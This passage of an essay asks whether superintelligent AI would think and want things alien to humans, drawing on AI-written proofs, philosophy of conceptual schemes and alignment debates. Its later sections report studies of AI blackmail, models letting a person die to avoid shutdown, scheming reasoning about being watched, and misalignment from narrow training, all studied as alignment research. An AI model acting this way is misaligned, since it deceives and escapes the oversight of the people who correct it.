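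Weinreich also describes an experiment that supports the continuity view. Ronnie Cheng gave an AI system called Danus the problem from his finished but unreleased paper in matroid theory, a branch of combinatorics. Danus solved it with a proof equivalent to his, without having seen his work. This is a single case, and Cheng chose a problem that already had a human solution. Still, a system that thought in very different ways would probably not have found the same argument.

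These results suggest that AI proofs are hard to read more because of how models and their users produce them than because of the ideas in them. But the results aren't a fair sample, since people tend to notice and discuss the proofs they can at least partly understand.

### How AI proofs of Euclid differ from the original

*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looks for regular differences between human and AI proofs. The researchers had language models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, a Greek textbook from about 300 BC. For each proposition, the model received only the statement and a list of what it could cite: Euclid's definitions, his ten basic assumptions and the earlier propositions. Claude Opus 4.6 worked through the whole book three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. The researchers then compared the citations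 in each proof with those in Thomas Heath's English translation.

They measured overlap with the Jaccard similarity,

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which is the number of items that both proofs cite divided by the number that at least one of them cites. Euclid's first proposition constructs an equilateral triangle. Suppose one proof of it cites four items, and another cites the same four plus the definition of an equilateral triangle. They share four items out of five, so the similarity is 0.8, although the arguments are the same.

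The three Opus runs had an average similarity of 0.68 with one another and 0.37 with Heath's text. The second figure is low partly because Opus's proofs average nearly eight citations and Heath's about four. Even if the average Opus proof cited everything that Heath's does, the similarity would be only about 0.53.

Many of the extra citations are to definitions and basic assumptions, which account for about 40% of citations in Opus's proofs, compared with 13% in Heath's text. Li and colleagues describe this style as "building from the ground up". Proposition 5.18, on ratios, is an extreme case. Heath's proof assumes that the claim is false and uses three earlier propositions to reach a contradiction. The AI proof verifies the claim directly from the definition of proportion, so the two have no citations in common.

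Even when the routes differed, about 47% of the citations that only Opus used were to material that the human proof depended on indirectly. So Opus often argued from the earlier results behind a proposition, where Euclid cited the proposition itself. This can make a proof tedious, since Opus averaged 568 words and Fable 702, compared with 314 in Heath. But GPT-6 Astra averaged only 375, and a patient student could follow any of these arguments. Telling Astra to prefer established propositions had almost no effect, although training might.

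An AI judge also sorted the proofs by whether they followed Heath's line of argument or took a genuinely different route.

| Model | Runs | Different routes, out of 465 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 119–138 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 34 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 161 |

Fable 5.1 and Astra are both newer and more capable than Opus 4.6, but one moved closer to Heath and the other further away. There is no simple trend with capability here, and two single runs couldn't establish one. For Opus, human experts reviewed a sample of the AI judge's decisions about different routes, while the figures for the other two models come from the AI judge alone.

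Difficulty had a more consistent effect on Opus. The share of its proofs that took a different route rose from 10% for the propositions with the shortest human proofs to 69% for those with the longest. This could support the alien-mind view, because a superintelligence would mostly work on hard problems. But a long proof has more places to diverge, so two people working separately would probably also differ more on long proofs.

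The study compares the AI proofs with only one human text, so it can't show how much other human mathematicians would diverge from that text. A modern mathematician might also cite definitions that Euclid left unstated and prove many of the propositions by another route. If ten mathematicians reproved the *Elements* under the same rules, their proofs might resemble one another more than Heath's Euclid, just as the AI runs did. The models also had to list every item they used, which ancient readers didn't demand of Euclid. The study therefore shows that Opus has a stable style that differs from that of the *Elements*, but it can't separate machine habits from modern ones.

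### What happens after a proof passes its checks

In August, before the Riemann proof appeared, Tao (2026) divided the life of a mathematical result into five stages in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*. First, someone generates a proof, and second, someone verifies it. The third stage is exposition, writing the proof so that others can follow it. Fourth, other mathematicians digest and accept the result by refereeing it and using it in their own work. In the last stage, canonicalization, they give the result "its right proof rather than its first proof", connect it to related results and put it into textbooks. Tao considers this the slowest and most valuable stage. He points out that AI's success in mathematics depends on it, because the models learned from theories people had polished this way.

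The Riemann proof went through the first two stages in less than seven weeks, from the start of work on the Lean version on 6 October to the end of outside checks on 21 November. The other stages have hardly begun. Tao expects this to become common and calls the condition "proof indigestion", in which proofs pile up faster than people can check them, write them up, referee them or work them into a theory. A website that collects problems posed by Paul Erdős already has dozens of AI proofs. Experts have not volunteered to vouch for many of these, and most could go unread even if they are legible.

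AI was still weak at exposition when Tao wrote, often dwelling on trivial steps and hurrying past the most interesting ones. Tao also warns about text so smooth that the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. Human authors leave traces of difficulty, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers can use these to see where to slow down. Tao came to understand Jean Bourgain's way of thinking by struggling angrily through his papers as a young man.

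The First Proof project tested whether AI could write proofs that experts would accept. Mathematicians contributed research problems they had solved but never posted online. In the second batch, which Tao summarises, four AI systems tried ten problems, and expert referees judged the solutions for correctness and exposition. For seven of the ten, at least one system produced a solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

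Weinreich criticises the project for taking money from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the companies whose systems it evaluated, and for passing some of it to the referees as research grants. The result is still useful evidence that a model can prove something new to it in a form specialists can follow. But all ten problems already had human solutions, so the result can't show whether proofs beyond current human ability would be equally readable. The systems also used models that were public in May, and stronger ones have appeared since.

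Some philosophers think a proof that nobody understands lacks something essential. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that people should be able to understand a proof, share it and gain insight from it. For most of history, a person who proved a theorem had to grasp the ideas that make it true, and could pass them on. Readers also didn't have to take anybody's word for the theorem, since they could in principle check every step of the proof themselves.

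This objection concerns the purpose of proofs and doesn't cast doubt on the Riemann hypothesis. Lean partly answers it, because Rubinstein published the scripts for his checks and anyone with enough computing power can repeat them. A sceptic then has to trust a fairly small checking program and read five theorem statements to check that they express the right claims. This arguably requires less trust than the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof by many authors that fills well over 10,000 journal pages. But at least one person once understood why each part of that classification worked, while the Riemann proof may contain parts that nobody has understood yet.

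De Toffoli and Duede have a stronger case on insight. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, write that a satisfying proof gives a causal story of how the conclusion came about. It shows which parts matter most and which are routine, so mathematicians can judge whether the method will work elsewhere. A checking program gives them none of that. In September, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, made a similar point in a letter that Li and colleagues quote, calling problem-solving only a proxy for understanding.

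However, mathematicians may be able to use a proof before anyone can fully explain it. McBurnett reports that within ten days the company Axiom extended Alpöge's method to further cases of a broader hypothesis, though the extension still depends on three published theorems. If AI systems can generalise one another's proofs in this way, mathematics could keep advancing while human understanding fell behind. People would then know that more and more statements are true without having learned why, as with the solved chess endgames.

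Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case, because a program can check every step of a proof, which lets people be certain of a theorem before they understand it. A new economic policy or a plan for a clinical trial can't be checked this way, so people who couldn't follow the reasoning behind it would have to try it out, often at some risk, or do without it.

### Ideas that experts were unlikely to have

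Alpöge describes receiving a new idea from Claude. The argument for the Riemann hypothesis needed a chain of transformations called theta lifts, but it wasn't clear how long the chain should be. Claude suggested using about √X links to study the primes up to X, or about 1,000 links for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this to astonish other number theorists, but added, "And yet, what else could it be?"

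That reaction fits the kind of idea Artiles and colleagues set out to find by computer, one that makes sense but that no existing research community was likely to try. Communities have habits because researchers' training, colleagues and funding all favour some questions over others. A model trained on papers from every branch of number theory has fewer such habits, and might combine tools that the same person seldom knows.

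The search inherently favors ideas that people will understand. An idea couldn't appear in the ranking if it needed a building block absent from past papers, and a sound combination unlike anything in the literature would probably score badly for coherence. So the method can't determine whether some ideas are entirely beyond human understanding.

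## Whether any thought is beyond human understanding in principle

Most attempts to settle whether some ideas are beyond human understanding have been philosophical, and the best-known ones concern foreign languages or extraterrestrials.

### Whether we could recognise a wholly foreign way of thinking

Some philosophers and linguists hold that cultures can have different conceptual schemes, or systems of concepts that organise experience, and that people with one scheme may be unable to express the thoughts of people with another. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), the philosopher Donald Davidson doubted that this makes sense. He pointed out that the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf claimed Hopi and English could not be "calibrated", but used English to tell his readers what Hopi sentences meant.

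Davidson treated a scheme as a set of languages that people can translate into one another. A wholly alien scheme would then belong to a language of which we could translate no significant part. His argument against this runs roughly as follows:

1. To count as a conceptual scheme, a set of sentences must be largely true.
2. We have no idea of what makes sentences true in another language apart from translating them into our own.
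3. So we could never have grounds for calling something a conceptual scheme if we could translate none of it.

He reached the first premise by examining two common metaphors, that a scheme organises reality and that it fits the evidence. Organising a closet means arranging the shoes and shirts in it, and a language that arranged the same shoes and shirts would have words for them. Fitting all possible evidence just means being true. The second premise draws on the logician Alfred Tarski. A theory of truth for German, written in English, should imply that "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white, and "snow is white" is a translation of the German sentence.

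One might try to argue by small steps that an untranslatable language could exist. Suppose we could translate Saturnian but not Plutonian, and Saturnians could translate Plutonian. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating. If they told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had understood their word for "translating".

Davidson also considered languages that we could translate only in part. Suppose a friend with good eyesight watches a ketch sail by and calls it a yawl. The friend probably uses the word "yawl" differently, rather than having misjudged where the mast is. We interpret people by assuming that they are right about most things, and we can make sense of a disagreement only against that background. We then don't have to decide whether a remaining difference lies in their concepts or in their beliefs. Davidson concluded that we can't intelligibly say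 either that conceptual schemes differ or that everyone shares one, so his argument supports the continuity view less than it might seem to.

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the philosopher Thomas Nagel makes a well-known objection to Davidson's argument that talk of concepts we could never form is empty. Nagel imagines people who never develop beyond the mental age of nine and so cannot form the concepts needed to understand Gödel's theorem. One of them could make the same argument about those concepts, and the conclusion would be false. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) objects to a different step, arguing that Davidson equivocates when he infers from the lack of untranslatable languages that there are no alternative schemes.

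Speech is not our only evidence of thought. AlphaZero had no language, but its victories gave chess players good reason to believe that it had ideas they lacked. Davidson could reply that people recognise a victory only because they and the program play by the same rules. That seems right, and it counts against the possibility of a mind that shares nothing with us. But a mind could share the rules of chess with us and still have many ideas that we can't follow. Davidson himself allowed that a language may have words with no equivalent in another, as long as translation generally succeeds.

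### Ideas that any problem-solver would find

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought that people could talk to intelligent aliens if the aliens were willing. Minsky (1985), in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, calls his own arguments "very weak", but they add something that Davidson's lacks, a reason to expect common ground:

1. Every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials.
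2. Managing these limits requires ways to represent objects, causes and goals, and a mind that evolves will come across the simplest ways first.
3. Some simple ideas have no close alternatives. Anything that resembles them is either identical or far more complicated.
4. So intelligent beings of different origins will tend to arrive at the same basic ideas.

For the second premise, Minsky considers a scene with 50 features, which has 2⁵⁰ subsets of features, about a quadrillion. A creature that couldn't group features into objects would never see the same thing twice, so it could never learn from experience.

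The third premise comes partly from an experiment. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow began to work through all possible Turing machines, which are simple abstract computers that follow a finite set of rules. They started with the smallest sets of rules. Most of the first few thousand machines stopped, erased their input or got stuck in a loop. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by adding one symbol to a string again and again. Arithmetic is also hard to change in small ways. If we try to leave out the number 4 and say that 2 + 2 = 5, then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9. Once the system is consistent again, we have only renamed the ordinary numbers.

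A few thousand tiny machines are a narrow basis for a claim about minds. Neural networks also don't begin with the smallest possible program, because their designers fix the size before training. Two minds may also share an idea but use different methods, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku does the same arithmetic as everyone else but reaches the answer by an unusual route.

On the point that matters most for superintelligence, Minsky concedes that complicated ideas must have many alternatives, and that aliens who had evolved far beyond us might have concerns and conceptions we couldn't understand. He hoped we could still talk to them about how they keep account of space and time. His argument therefore supports a shared starting point for the sort of interpretation Davidson describes, but it gives little reason to think that people could understand such minds completely.

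### Whether all explainers have the same reach

The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. The physicist David Deutsch rejects this in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, in a passage that the online discussion *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* quotes at length. He adds more about hardware in an interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *David Deutsch*. Put together, the argument is:

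1. Brains and computers are both universal, which means that either can run any program if it has enough time and memory.
2. So the hardware of one mind can differ from that of another only in speed and memory, and people can add more of both.
3. If people still couldn't understand something, the world would not be fully explicable.
4. We have no good reason to believe that.
5. So people can understand anything that any other mind can explain.

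Deutsch argues that any special equipment a mind might have for certain ideas must itself be a kind of computer. If someone were born without the part of the brain needed for mathematical insight, a device that calculated the right signals and sent them to the rest of the brain would do the same job.

The first premise holds for computation, but running a program is different from understanding it. In *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, one commenter points out that a person with unlimited time and paper could calculate a value of the Ackermann function, which grows extraordinarily fast, and be unable to make sense of the result. Another says that in kindergarten they could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic without knowing why they were doing it.

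Deutsch doesn't think hardware is enough. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he says that people who think in terms of pride and fear, as he supposes prehistoric people did, would have to learn much more than English to understand quantum computers. He thinks they could, because he believes a mind either has the ability to create explanations or lacks it. He thinks a cat that works out how to open a door is following a sophisticated program in its genes. If he is right, the chimpanzee's relation to us is a poor model for our relation to superintelligence. But he only guesses that every true AI would be a general-purpose explainer like us, and intermediate levels might exist.

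The third premise is also doubtful. The world could be explicable to some other kind of mind but not to ours. Deutsch considers this possibility as arbitrary as an appeal to the supernatural. He says that anyone who calls a problem insoluble must explain why, as mathematicians did when they proved that some questions are undecidable. Even then, he argues, people can understand a great deal about a function whose values they cannot calculate.

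The philosopher Colin McGinn tried to give an explanation of this kind in a 1989 paper, *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* He called a mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't extend to grasping that property. A monkey may be able to grasp properties that a rat can't, and McGinn saw no reason why humans should be the first animals without such limits. His example was whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. We perceive only physical features when we examine a brain, and we find only experiences when we look inward. He argued that the theories we build to explain one kind of observation introduce more things of the same kind. The link between the brain and experience could therefore be natural and still be permanently closed to us.

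McGinn's general point is hard to deny, because a finite brain that evolved for other purposes could well have blind spots. His example is less convincing. Physicists have formed concepts such as curved space-time through mathematics and analogy rather than perception, so we may be able to form more concepts than he allowed. We would also see a long record of failure if the problem were merely very hard.

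AI could provide better evidence. Suppose one AI system could teach an idea to weaker systems in an afternoon, and all of them used it to do things people wanted done, but able people made no progress in understanding it after years of instruction. Cognitive closure would then be a reasonable explanation. Nobody has reported a case like this. The chess grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions did learn from them, though only concepts that a weaker program could also learn.

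### Counting what language can describe

Pierucci and colleagues argue mathematically that there are more possible distinctions inside a network than any language can describe. They treat the network's internal state as a list of infinitely precise numbers, so there are infinitely many possible states. A property is any set of these states. One set might contain all the states in which the model represents Paris, while most sets would mean nothing to anyone.

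A description is a finite string of symbols, whether in English, mathematics or computer code. We can list all possible descriptions in order of length, so they are countable. Since each description picks out at most one property, we can also list the properties that have descriptions as P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on.

Georg Cantor found a way to construct something that such a list must leave out. Given an endless sequence of different states s₁, s₂, s₃, …, we can define a new property D that includes s₁ exactly when P₁ doesn't, s₂ exactly when P₂ doesn't, and so on. D then differs from every property on the list in at least one state, from P₁ over s₁, from P₂ over s₂, and so on, so no description picks it out.

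Following the last paragraph's short recipe for D requires knowing which property every description stands for, and the original language can't express all of that. A richer language could describe D but would miss other properties. Every language has such gaps, though any given property can be described in some possible language.

Real networks are also finite, as Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge, because computers store numbers with limited precision. A network with N possible states has 2ᴺ properties, and a table with a yes or no for each state can describe any of them. Ten on-off units have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. The number of properties then has 309 digits, but a table of 1,024 answers specifies any one of them. For a list of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each, the table would need 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ answers, far more than anyone could store. The properties of a finite network that we cannot grasp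 are therefore ones that would take too long to describe.

The existence of a property also doesn't show that a model uses it. Pierucci and colleagues call something a representation only if it tracks a regularity and takes part in the model's computation. They say the counting argument doesn't settle whether any indescribable property meets both conditions.

There is a simple reason to think that every distinction an AI model draws can be written down. A model with 30 billion parameters of 16 bits each fits in a 60-gigabyte file. That file and the rules for running it determine how the model responds to any input, so they indirectly describe every distinction it can draw. Specifying one distinction takes only the file, the rules and a note on where to look. A property whose shortest description was much longer than that could play no part in what the model does.

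The counting argument therefore gives no reason to believe that AI has inexpressible thoughts. But such a description may explain nothing. Pierucci and colleagues ask what lies halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If a network represents each as a list of numbers, we can average the two lists and write down the midpoint exactly, but we still would not know what the midpoint meant, or whether it meant anything to the model.

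### Explanations that are too long to read

Deutsch's argument implies that a person could in principle understand an explanation that took a thousand years to read, because they would lack only time, but such an explanation would be useless in practice. A machine that read a million times faster would finish in about nine hours, so people would need much faster brains to keep up. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Deutsch, questioned whether anyone could expand a brain's speed and memory so easily. A commenter in *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* adds that an enhanced person might come to understand anything but be unable to explain it to their unenhanced self.

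Mathematicians met this difficulty long before large language models. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions match. Their proof needed a computer to check more than a thousand cases. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) reports Appel's recollection that the audience at an early talk on the proof split by age. Those over forty couldn't believe a proof by computer, while those under forty couldn't believe one with 700 pages of hand calculations.

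The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the four-colour proof was of a new kind. Traditionally, a proof convinces people, can be written in a formal system, and is surveyable, which means that a person can look it over and check it. The four-colour proof was not surveyable, because nobody could check the calculations in a lifetime. Trust in the theorem therefore depended partly on trust in a machine, and Tymoczko concluded that mathematics now relied on experiments. Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of it, since a proof that one mathematician can't follow is still a proof in the ordinary sense.

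Secco and Pereira point out that Tymoczko used "survey" both for checking each step and for taking in the whole. They borrow a distinction from a later writer, Bassler, who calls the first local surveyability and the second global surveyability, meaning a grasp of why the steps are enough to prove the theorem. The four-colour proof is fairly easy to survey globally. If some maps needed five colours, one of them would be the smallest. Appel and Haken showed that this map would have to contain at least one arrangement of regions from a fixed list, and that any arrangement on the list would lead to a smaller map that also needed five colours, which is a contradiction. Many people can understand this argument, although none of them could check every case by hand.

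*Truth Without Comprehension* (2025) asks what it would mean to understand a result whose proof has more steps than anyone could trace in a lifetime. The four-colour theorem suggests that people can understand the plan of a proof and leave the details to a machine, as long as there is a plan simple enough to state.

A proof's strangeness also need not match its length. Aaronson, in *Death of proof greatly exaggerated*, contrasts two computer proofs. William McCune's 1996 solution to the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra, takes up half a page, but its substitutions are so odd that nobody had found them in 60 years. Anyone with the right training can check it, so even a very strange idea can be expressed briefly. The other proof, from 2016, shows that if we colour every whole number red or blue, some three numbers of the same colour will satisfy a² + b² = c², as 3, 4 and 5 do. It fills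 200 terabytes. If each byte were a letter, a person reading 25 letters a second without sleep would need about 250,000 years to read it. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, has no doubt that it is a proof, but says that people can survey only tiny parts of it.

For the continuity view, the length of an explanation matters much more than whether a thought can be expressed at all. Nobody has found an inexpressible thought in a model, but people already have proofs that are too long to read, including one of 200 terabytes. More time or better teaching would not help people understand a truly inexpressible thought. If an explanation is only too long, they can look for a shorter version or divide the work, as mathematicians did to classify the finite simple groups, though then perhaps nobody understands all of it.

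AI-written proofs can often be shortened by stating an intermediate result once and reusing it. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) found that AI-written formal proofs achieve only 31% of the logical compression available, compared with 73% in mathlib, a large library of mathematics written for Lean. Among proofs that call no automated tools, the figures are 55% and 86%. Much of the length of AI proofs therefore seems to be a matter of style, which better training or editing could change.

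However, some proofs must be long. Suppose that every provable statement of n symbols had a proof no longer than some limit that a computer could calculate from n. A computer could then test whether any statement was provable by checking every text up to that length. Work by Alonzo Church and Alan Turing in 1936 implies that no program can do this for a consistent system that includes ordinary arithmetic. So no computable limit exists, and some short theorems have only enormously long proofs. The same is true for any mind that works from the same axioms, however intelligent.

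Paulson thinks most facts obtained by calculation have no short proof, but few of them have important consequences. If the same is true of what a superintelligence discovers, people could ignore most of the unreadable results and study the rest. The continuity view would be much harder to defend if the results people needed most, such as a proof that a new AI system was safe, had no short explanation.

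## Whether human-like thinking brings human-like goals

An AI could explain its reasoning clearly and still have terrible goals. Con artists understand honesty and trust well, since they make a living by knowing what will put people at ease, but they don't let honesty guide what they do. Similarly, a model that predicts human text has to learn what people mean by "fair" and "cruel", but it could use that knowledge without having fairness as a goal. The continuity view might therefore be right that an AI would share human concepts but wrong that it would share human goals.

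### The argument that training produces alien motives

The best-known case for alien goals is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. They argue that if anyone makes a superintelligence with methods like today's, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", a passage that *IABIED Book Review* quotes in full. In a talk that December, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, set out the book's central argument roughly as follows:

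1. AIs made with anything like current techniques will end up with a tangle of strange drives that happen to produce highly rewarded behaviour in training.
2. What these AIs most want will be a world that is almost worthless by human standards.
3. A superintelligent AI of this kind will be able to take over the world and reshape it to suit those wants.
4. So if people build superintelligence this way, it will create an almost worthless world.

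Yudkowsky and Soares support the claim about strange drives by comparing training with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, but it gave people a collection of drives that led to children in the conditions of the time, rather than a simple wish for as many children as possible. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares mentions our taste for sweet things, which once led people to fruit and now also leads them to ice cream. He expects the same of AI. A weak system whose aims differ slightly from what its developers intended may do mostly what they want, but the difference can become very large once the system is more capable.

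Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training a model on human text would give it human-like goals. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a particular bar. She doesn't get drunk, since that would spoil her predictions. They also doubt that a model would learn to predict anger by becoming angry. People can use their own feelings as a guide to other people's because all human brains have much the same structure, but a network starts out with nothing in common with the people it predicts. They conclude that a model trained to express noble feelings would only be performing them.

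The comparison between a network and an actress playing a drunk relies on a convenient example, because drunkenness makes people worse at predicting. Patience or curiosity would not hinder the actress and might help her. The comparison also assumes that she has aims of her own offstage. A network might have no aims apart from those of the characters it plays, in which case there would be no performer separate from the characters.

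Yudkowsky and Soares think even fairly human values might not be enough. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also from the supplement, considers a superintelligence that has almost all human values but no preference for novelty. To see why this could matter, suppose an AI divides 100 units of resources between comfort and novelty, and the worth of the result to people is the two amounts multiplied together. An even split is worth 50 × 50 = 2,500. If an AI that cares only about comfort moves 10 units from novelty to comfort, the result is worth 60 × 40 = 2,400, a loss of 4%. If it moves all of them, the result is worth 100 × 0 = 0. The same flaw is therefore minor in an AI that pursues its aim mildly but ruinous in one that pursues it as far as possible. This depends on novelty being indispensable. If the worth to people were the sum of the two amounts, moving units to comfort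 would not reduce it.

An AI's fondness for humans might not save us either. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that values a rare kind of symmetry found in human bodies. The people alive today are not as symmetrical as people could be, so the AI would do better by its own standard by replacing them.

### Whether current AIs behave like aliens

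Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that the book relies on parables where it should have evidence. They point out that the chapter on why AI would have alien motives includes an 800-word dialogue between two extraterrestrials and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI called Mink, but almost no research on real systems. The three published the essay on the website of Mechanize, a company they founded that helps AI developers train systems to automate work, so they have a financial interest in the outcome of this debate.

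In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that truly wants to help and one with stranger drives would both be helpful in ordinary situations, so people have to look at unusual ones to tell the two apart. The real cases they list include a Claude model that resorted to blackmail in a test, models that chose to let a person die to avoid being shut down in an invented scenario, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this is recognisably human, since Hitler was a person and people blackmail and flatter one another and cheat at their work.

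This reply is convincing about the listed cases, which do look more like bad human behaviour than like anything new. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect a model trained on human text to misbehave in human ways, whatever its underlying motives are. Barnett and colleagues object that a theory compatible with any behaviour can't be tested. They write that a coworker who brings cookies to the office might be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence. The comparison is a little unfair, because we know that coworkers have brains like ours, grew up among people and rarely poison anyone. We know much less about what a new kind of system will do once it has far more power. A commenter on the forum pointed out that some dangerous behaviour, such as a well-planned deception, can't appear until a system is capable of it. That is true, and it could explain why evidence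 is missing, but it isn't a substitute for that evidence.

Barnett and colleagues are more convincing when they criticise the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can act only on genes, which contain none of what an animal learns during its life. Training adjusts all of a network's numbers directly, so it resembles learning more than evolution. Learning can instil values, since children who grow up in a culture where everyone considers it wrong to lend money at interest will very probably come to think so too. *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* instead compares training to the work of breeders, who choose the traits they want. Carlsmith adds that evolution could never have made our ancestors care about genetic fitness itself, because they had no such concept. A language model learns the concepts of honesty and helpfulness early, so later training can make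 it care about them.

These differences weaken the analogy, but they don't show that training works as intended. Children also start with human brains and feelings, and some still reject what their parents taught them.

In an essay he wrote shortly before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith accuses some pessimists of counting evidence only when it supports their view. They took the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, as a sign that AI is hard to control, but didn't become more hopeful when later chatbots behaved well. In the misbehaviour he had seen by late 2025, models were mostly trying to complete a task, stay helpful or protect values they had learned in training. He knew of no especially worrying case in which an AI had escaped human control to pursue a truly strange goal.

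Carlsmith nevertheless finds it plausible that AI motives are alien underneath. One of his examples comes from research by OpenAI and Apollo Research on models that scheme against their developers. While a model was considering whether to cheat, its chain of thought contained phrases such as "they parted disclaim marinade". The wording is strange, but the surrounding text seems to be about being deployed and whether anyone is watching. As far as readers can understand the passage, the model's goal is more familiar than its wording.

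### How training could give a model a character

Marks and colleagues offer a reason to expect familiar goals. They call it the persona selection model, and it has four steps:

1. During pretraining, a model learns to simulate many characters, including real people, people in stories and fictional AIs.
2. Developers then present each conversation as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and the model writes the Assistant's lines.
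3. Later training changes the model's picture of what sort of character the Assistant is.
4. The traits of this character largely determine how the finished AI behaves.

The third step explains some odd experimental results. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write computer code with security flaws, and the model began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. In a related experiment, a model trained to use old-fashioned bird names said that the United States had 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. Neither set of training examples mentioned these topics. Marks and colleagues suggest that each training example changes the model's picture of the Assistant to fit the sort of character who would give that answer.

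The arithmetic of evidence shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a model begins with odds of 2 to 98 that the Assistant is malicious. A malicious programmer secretly adds a flaw half the time, while an honest one makes such a mistake 1% of the time, so each flawed program multiplies the odds by

P(flaw | malicious) / P(flaw | honest) = 0.5 / 0.01 = 50.

After one example the odds are 100 to 98, or about even. After two they are 5,000 to 98, which makes the Assistant 98% likely to be malicious. Suppose instead that the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a class on security. An honest programmer and a malicious one would both supply it, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. In practice, when researchers add such a request to the training examples, the model still learns to write the insecure code but doesn't become malicious in general. Marks and colleagues think training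 probably isn't purely this kind of updating, but they find it a useful approximation.

Evidence from inside the models also suggests that later training draws on characters the model already had. In 2025 Miles Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity in OpenAI's GPT-4o that strongly controlled the malicious behaviour caused by this kind of narrow training. The same pattern became active when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters. Christina Lu and colleagues found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. It exists before the later training begins, when it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

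Another example shows that fiction can supply a goal directly. Researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, a remark about being careful not to reveal a secret goal, and let the model continue. It wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Marks and colleagues consider it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's later training would have encouraged this. Making paperclips is the favourite illustration of an alien goal, and the model most likely picked it up from human culture, through writing about dangerous AI.

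If the persona selection model is right, an AI's dangerous behaviour should come from traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. Researchers would know what to look for, and could use examples of human deceit to find the corresponding patterns in a network. They could also add stories about admirable AIs to the training text. A 2026 study by Tice and others suggests that this can improve the resulting assistant's behaviour.

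### Whether something else is playing the character

In the rival shoggoth view, a hidden agent plays the Assistant. Marks and colleagues compare this agent to an actor playing Hamlet who makes the character argue for higher pay for actors. An audience that understood only Hamlet could not have predicted that speech. If the network is instead only a simulation engine, it has no plans for the Assistant, just as the laws of physics have no plans for us.

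In an intermediate possibility, a goal belongs to the mechanism that chooses which character the model plays. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to play an Alice who lies. Or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know who won, so neither character is lying, but the system as a whole misleads its users. Marks and colleagues expect such a switching mechanism to be simple and its goal to be fairly predictable from the training.

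Researchers can look for a hidden agent by checking what a model writes when it isn't playing a character. When Marks and colleagues left out the usual dialogue format and asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats, the model treated the request as a line in a programmer's data file and wrote the rest of the file, much as a model fresh from pretraining would. They take the usual absence of coherent goals outside conversations as evidence against the strongest versions of the shoggoth view. However, an agent that was good at hiding would also leave no sign of itself in these tests.

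In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message that broke off just before the result of a coin flip. The message said that heads would lead to an easy probability problem and tails to a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The model continued with heads 88% of the time and tails 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, it favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while the same model before later training usually gave each side about an even chance. The Assistant's preferences influenced the text even though the model was writing the user's words.

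This is evidence that later training does more than choose a character for one side of a dialogue, but it doesn't show what else the training does. The network may now have its own preferences that match the Assistant's, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to everything the network writes. Marks and colleagues don't think their observations strongly favour any of these views.

Evidence from inside a model could be more decisive. The shoggoth view would gain a lot of support if researchers found a goal that predicted a model's actions whichever character it played, and traced that goal to patterns unrelated to representing characters. The persona view would gain support if changing the Assistant's traits reliably changed what the AI did, even when the stakes were high. So far, researchers have found few patterns that exist only after later training, and in one study they made up less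 than 1% of the total. But Marks and colleagues warn that current tools may be better at finding patterns left over from pretraining, because those may be easier to interpret.

### What further training does to the character

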